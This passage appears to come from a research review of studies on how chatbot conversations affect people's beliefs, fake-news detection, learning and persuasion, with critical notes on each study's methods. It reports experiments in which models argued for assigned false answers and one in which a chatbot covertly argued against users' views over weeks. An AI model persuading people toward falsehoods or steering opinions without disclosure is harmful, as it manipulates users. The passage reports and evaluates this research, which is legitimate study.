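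This analysis was exploratory, and without the few conversations in which the model gave up its assigned answer, the pooled advantage could be due to chance. In a planned test in Experiment 4, human advisors persuaded people 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones. For GPT-5, the rates were 78% and 63%, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hints showed no truth advantage, so the advantage seems to depend on people hearing the arguments.

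Students who rated themselves as more expert in the subject gave more correct answers at the start but were no harder to persuade. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

### Whether people judge worse without the model

Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for a month to see whether discussing news with a model would teach them to recognize fakes. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They discussed these items with GPT-4o, which could search the web, and judged them again. Then they judged new items without help.

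Discussing the items with the model raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. The researchers had tested the model on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong, so this figure shows the benefit of a model that had answered every remaining item correctly. When participants judged new items on their own at the end of the session, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. Nearly all of the decline came from people mistaking fake items for real ones.

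The paper describes this as a decline in people's ability to detect misinformation. But the test at the start of each session is a better measure of lasting skill, because participants hadn't used the study's chatbot for two weeks and weren't tired from discussing four news items. On that test, accuracy fell by 6.8 points between week 0 and week 4, with a plausible range from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so there may or may not have been a real loss of skill.

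The study also had no control group that judged news for a month without AI. People may have become bored or started to rush, especially at the end of a 40-minute session, and Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate such causes from the effect of the model. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 left and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks. These losses can't explain the decline, because the analysis compares the same 67 people over time, but the result may not apply to those who left.

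Later items could have been harder too. The researchers drew items at random from a pool of 49, so there is no obvious reason for this, but they don't report how difficult each week's items were. Their analysis accounts for differences between people and not for differences between items. In a pool this small, a few convincing fakes could have made a noticeable difference. (The paper also reports 4,536 ratings, although 67 people following the described procedure would have given no more than 2,680.)

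*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) was a larger trial that did include a control group. It studied genuine photos with false captions and involved about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. Between October 2024 and February 2025, participants received links to sources, a written fact-check, a conversation with a chatbot based on Llama 3.1, or no fact-check. Before giving a verdict, the chatbot asked questions that led participants through the steps of checking a photo.

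Immediately afterward, people who had used the chatbot judged the items about 0.07 points more accurately than the control group on a five-point scale. Over the next week, they lost 0.10 points relative to the control group, though this change could be due to chance. By these estimates, they ended the week about as accurate as people who had received no fact-check. This is evidence that the benefit didn't last, but only weak evidence that the chatbot left anyone worse at judging photos.

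The decline is harder to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about when participants were debriefed. According to one passage, the researchers withheld the correct captions from the control group until after the second survey. According to another, they debriefed everyone after each survey. If the control group learned the correct captions after the first survey, it could have caught up for that reason alone.

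Results for repeated items also differed by country. In the United States, all three groups that received fact-checks did about half a point better than the control group on items they had seen before, and no better on new ones. Jaidka and colleagues attribute this to familiarity with the items, but the control group had seen their items before too, so it seems more likely that people remembered the corrections. In Singapore, chatbot users did worse on repeated items.

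Studies of schoolwork and problem solving have found clearer losses. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practiced math with or without GPT-4. The paper reports that students with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on a later exam without it. In an experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had just lost access to AI solved 57% of problems, compared with 74% in the control group.

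That second gap may be too large because of dropout. The final sample had 185 people in the AI group and 120 in the control group. If the groups started out equal in size and the 65 missing control participants would have solved only about 26% of the problems, the gap would disappear:

(120 × 74% + 65 × 26%) / 185 ≈ 57%

The researchers designed a second experiment to address this problem, and *Faster Completion, Less Learning* describes worse performance without AI as the overall result of the series. By contrast, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that some of the benefit remained when people no longer had the assistant. However, its follow-up questions were about the task people had just finished, so they could reuse what the assistant had told them. None of these three studies tested whether people could tell true claims from false ones.

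### Giving or withholding access for longer

Trials that provide a chatbot for days or weeks come closer to ordinary use. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave 1,463 California voters either a chatbot running on GPT-4o mini or the official voter guide. People could consult the chatbot or guide during a quiz in the first survey, and chatbot users did 18% better on in-depth questions. Both groups could keep using what they had been given for another week, then took a similar quiz without help. Their average scores didn't differ, so the chatbot had made answers easier to find but hadn't helped people remember more than the guide did. People who had used the chatbot more often during the week scored higher, but they may have been more interested in the election.

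The trial by Velez and colleagues lasted much longer. From June 2026, people used a chatbot the researchers built on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for another eight weeks. One version argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

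Eight weeks of using the persuasive version of the chatbot shifted opinions on basic income by 0.034 standard deviations. Some of the other participants had a single conversation openly devoted to the topic at the end, and it shifted their opinions by 0.36. The eight-week effect seems to have been smaller mainly because the subject rarely came up. Although participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, 40% of those with the persuasive version never saw basic income mentioned. If the chatbot affected only the other 60%, its effect on them was about 0.034 / 0.60 = 0.057 standard deviations, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

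Part of the remaining gap may come from timing, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while some of the hidden persuasion had happened weeks before the measurement. But if the effect of the open conversation had faded as much as the one about social media did, it would still have been about 0.22 standard deviations, nearly four times the 0.057 estimated for people who saw basic income mentioned.

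Opinions about basic income can't be scored as right or wrong, so the trial can't show whether anyone became better informed. It does suggest that tests of single conversations overestimate how much a chatbot changes beliefs about any one subject in ordinary use. This would also be true when the chatbot gives helpful information. Researchers who give people a chatbot for two months and then test their knowledge of tax law will probably find little effect if few participants discussed tax with it.

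Researchers can also take away access to AI, as Zhao and colleagues did. This lets them study people who already rely on AI, rather than only how new users start. The control group took a one-day break to make the study's aim harder to guess and to prevent uneven dropout between the groups. Zhao and colleagues report effects on loneliness and social life, not on knowledge. Everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, so the people who depend on it most may not have joined.

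No published trial appears to have given people a general-purpose chatbot for several weeks and then tested the accuracy of their beliefs about the world. A trial in Benin may soon provide such results. *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information* (Eke and colleagues, 2026) planned to recruit about 3,000 university students around the presidential election in April 2026, according to its registry entry. A third would get a chatbot on WhatsApp for about six weeks, a third would get the same chatbot and a fact-checking one, and the rest would get neither. The outcomes include beliefs about political issues and scores on a current-events quiz. The researchers also use paid quizzes to encourage chatbot use, so they will need to make sure that students take the final quiz without the chatbots. Otherwise, higher scores could mean only that students had looked up the answers.
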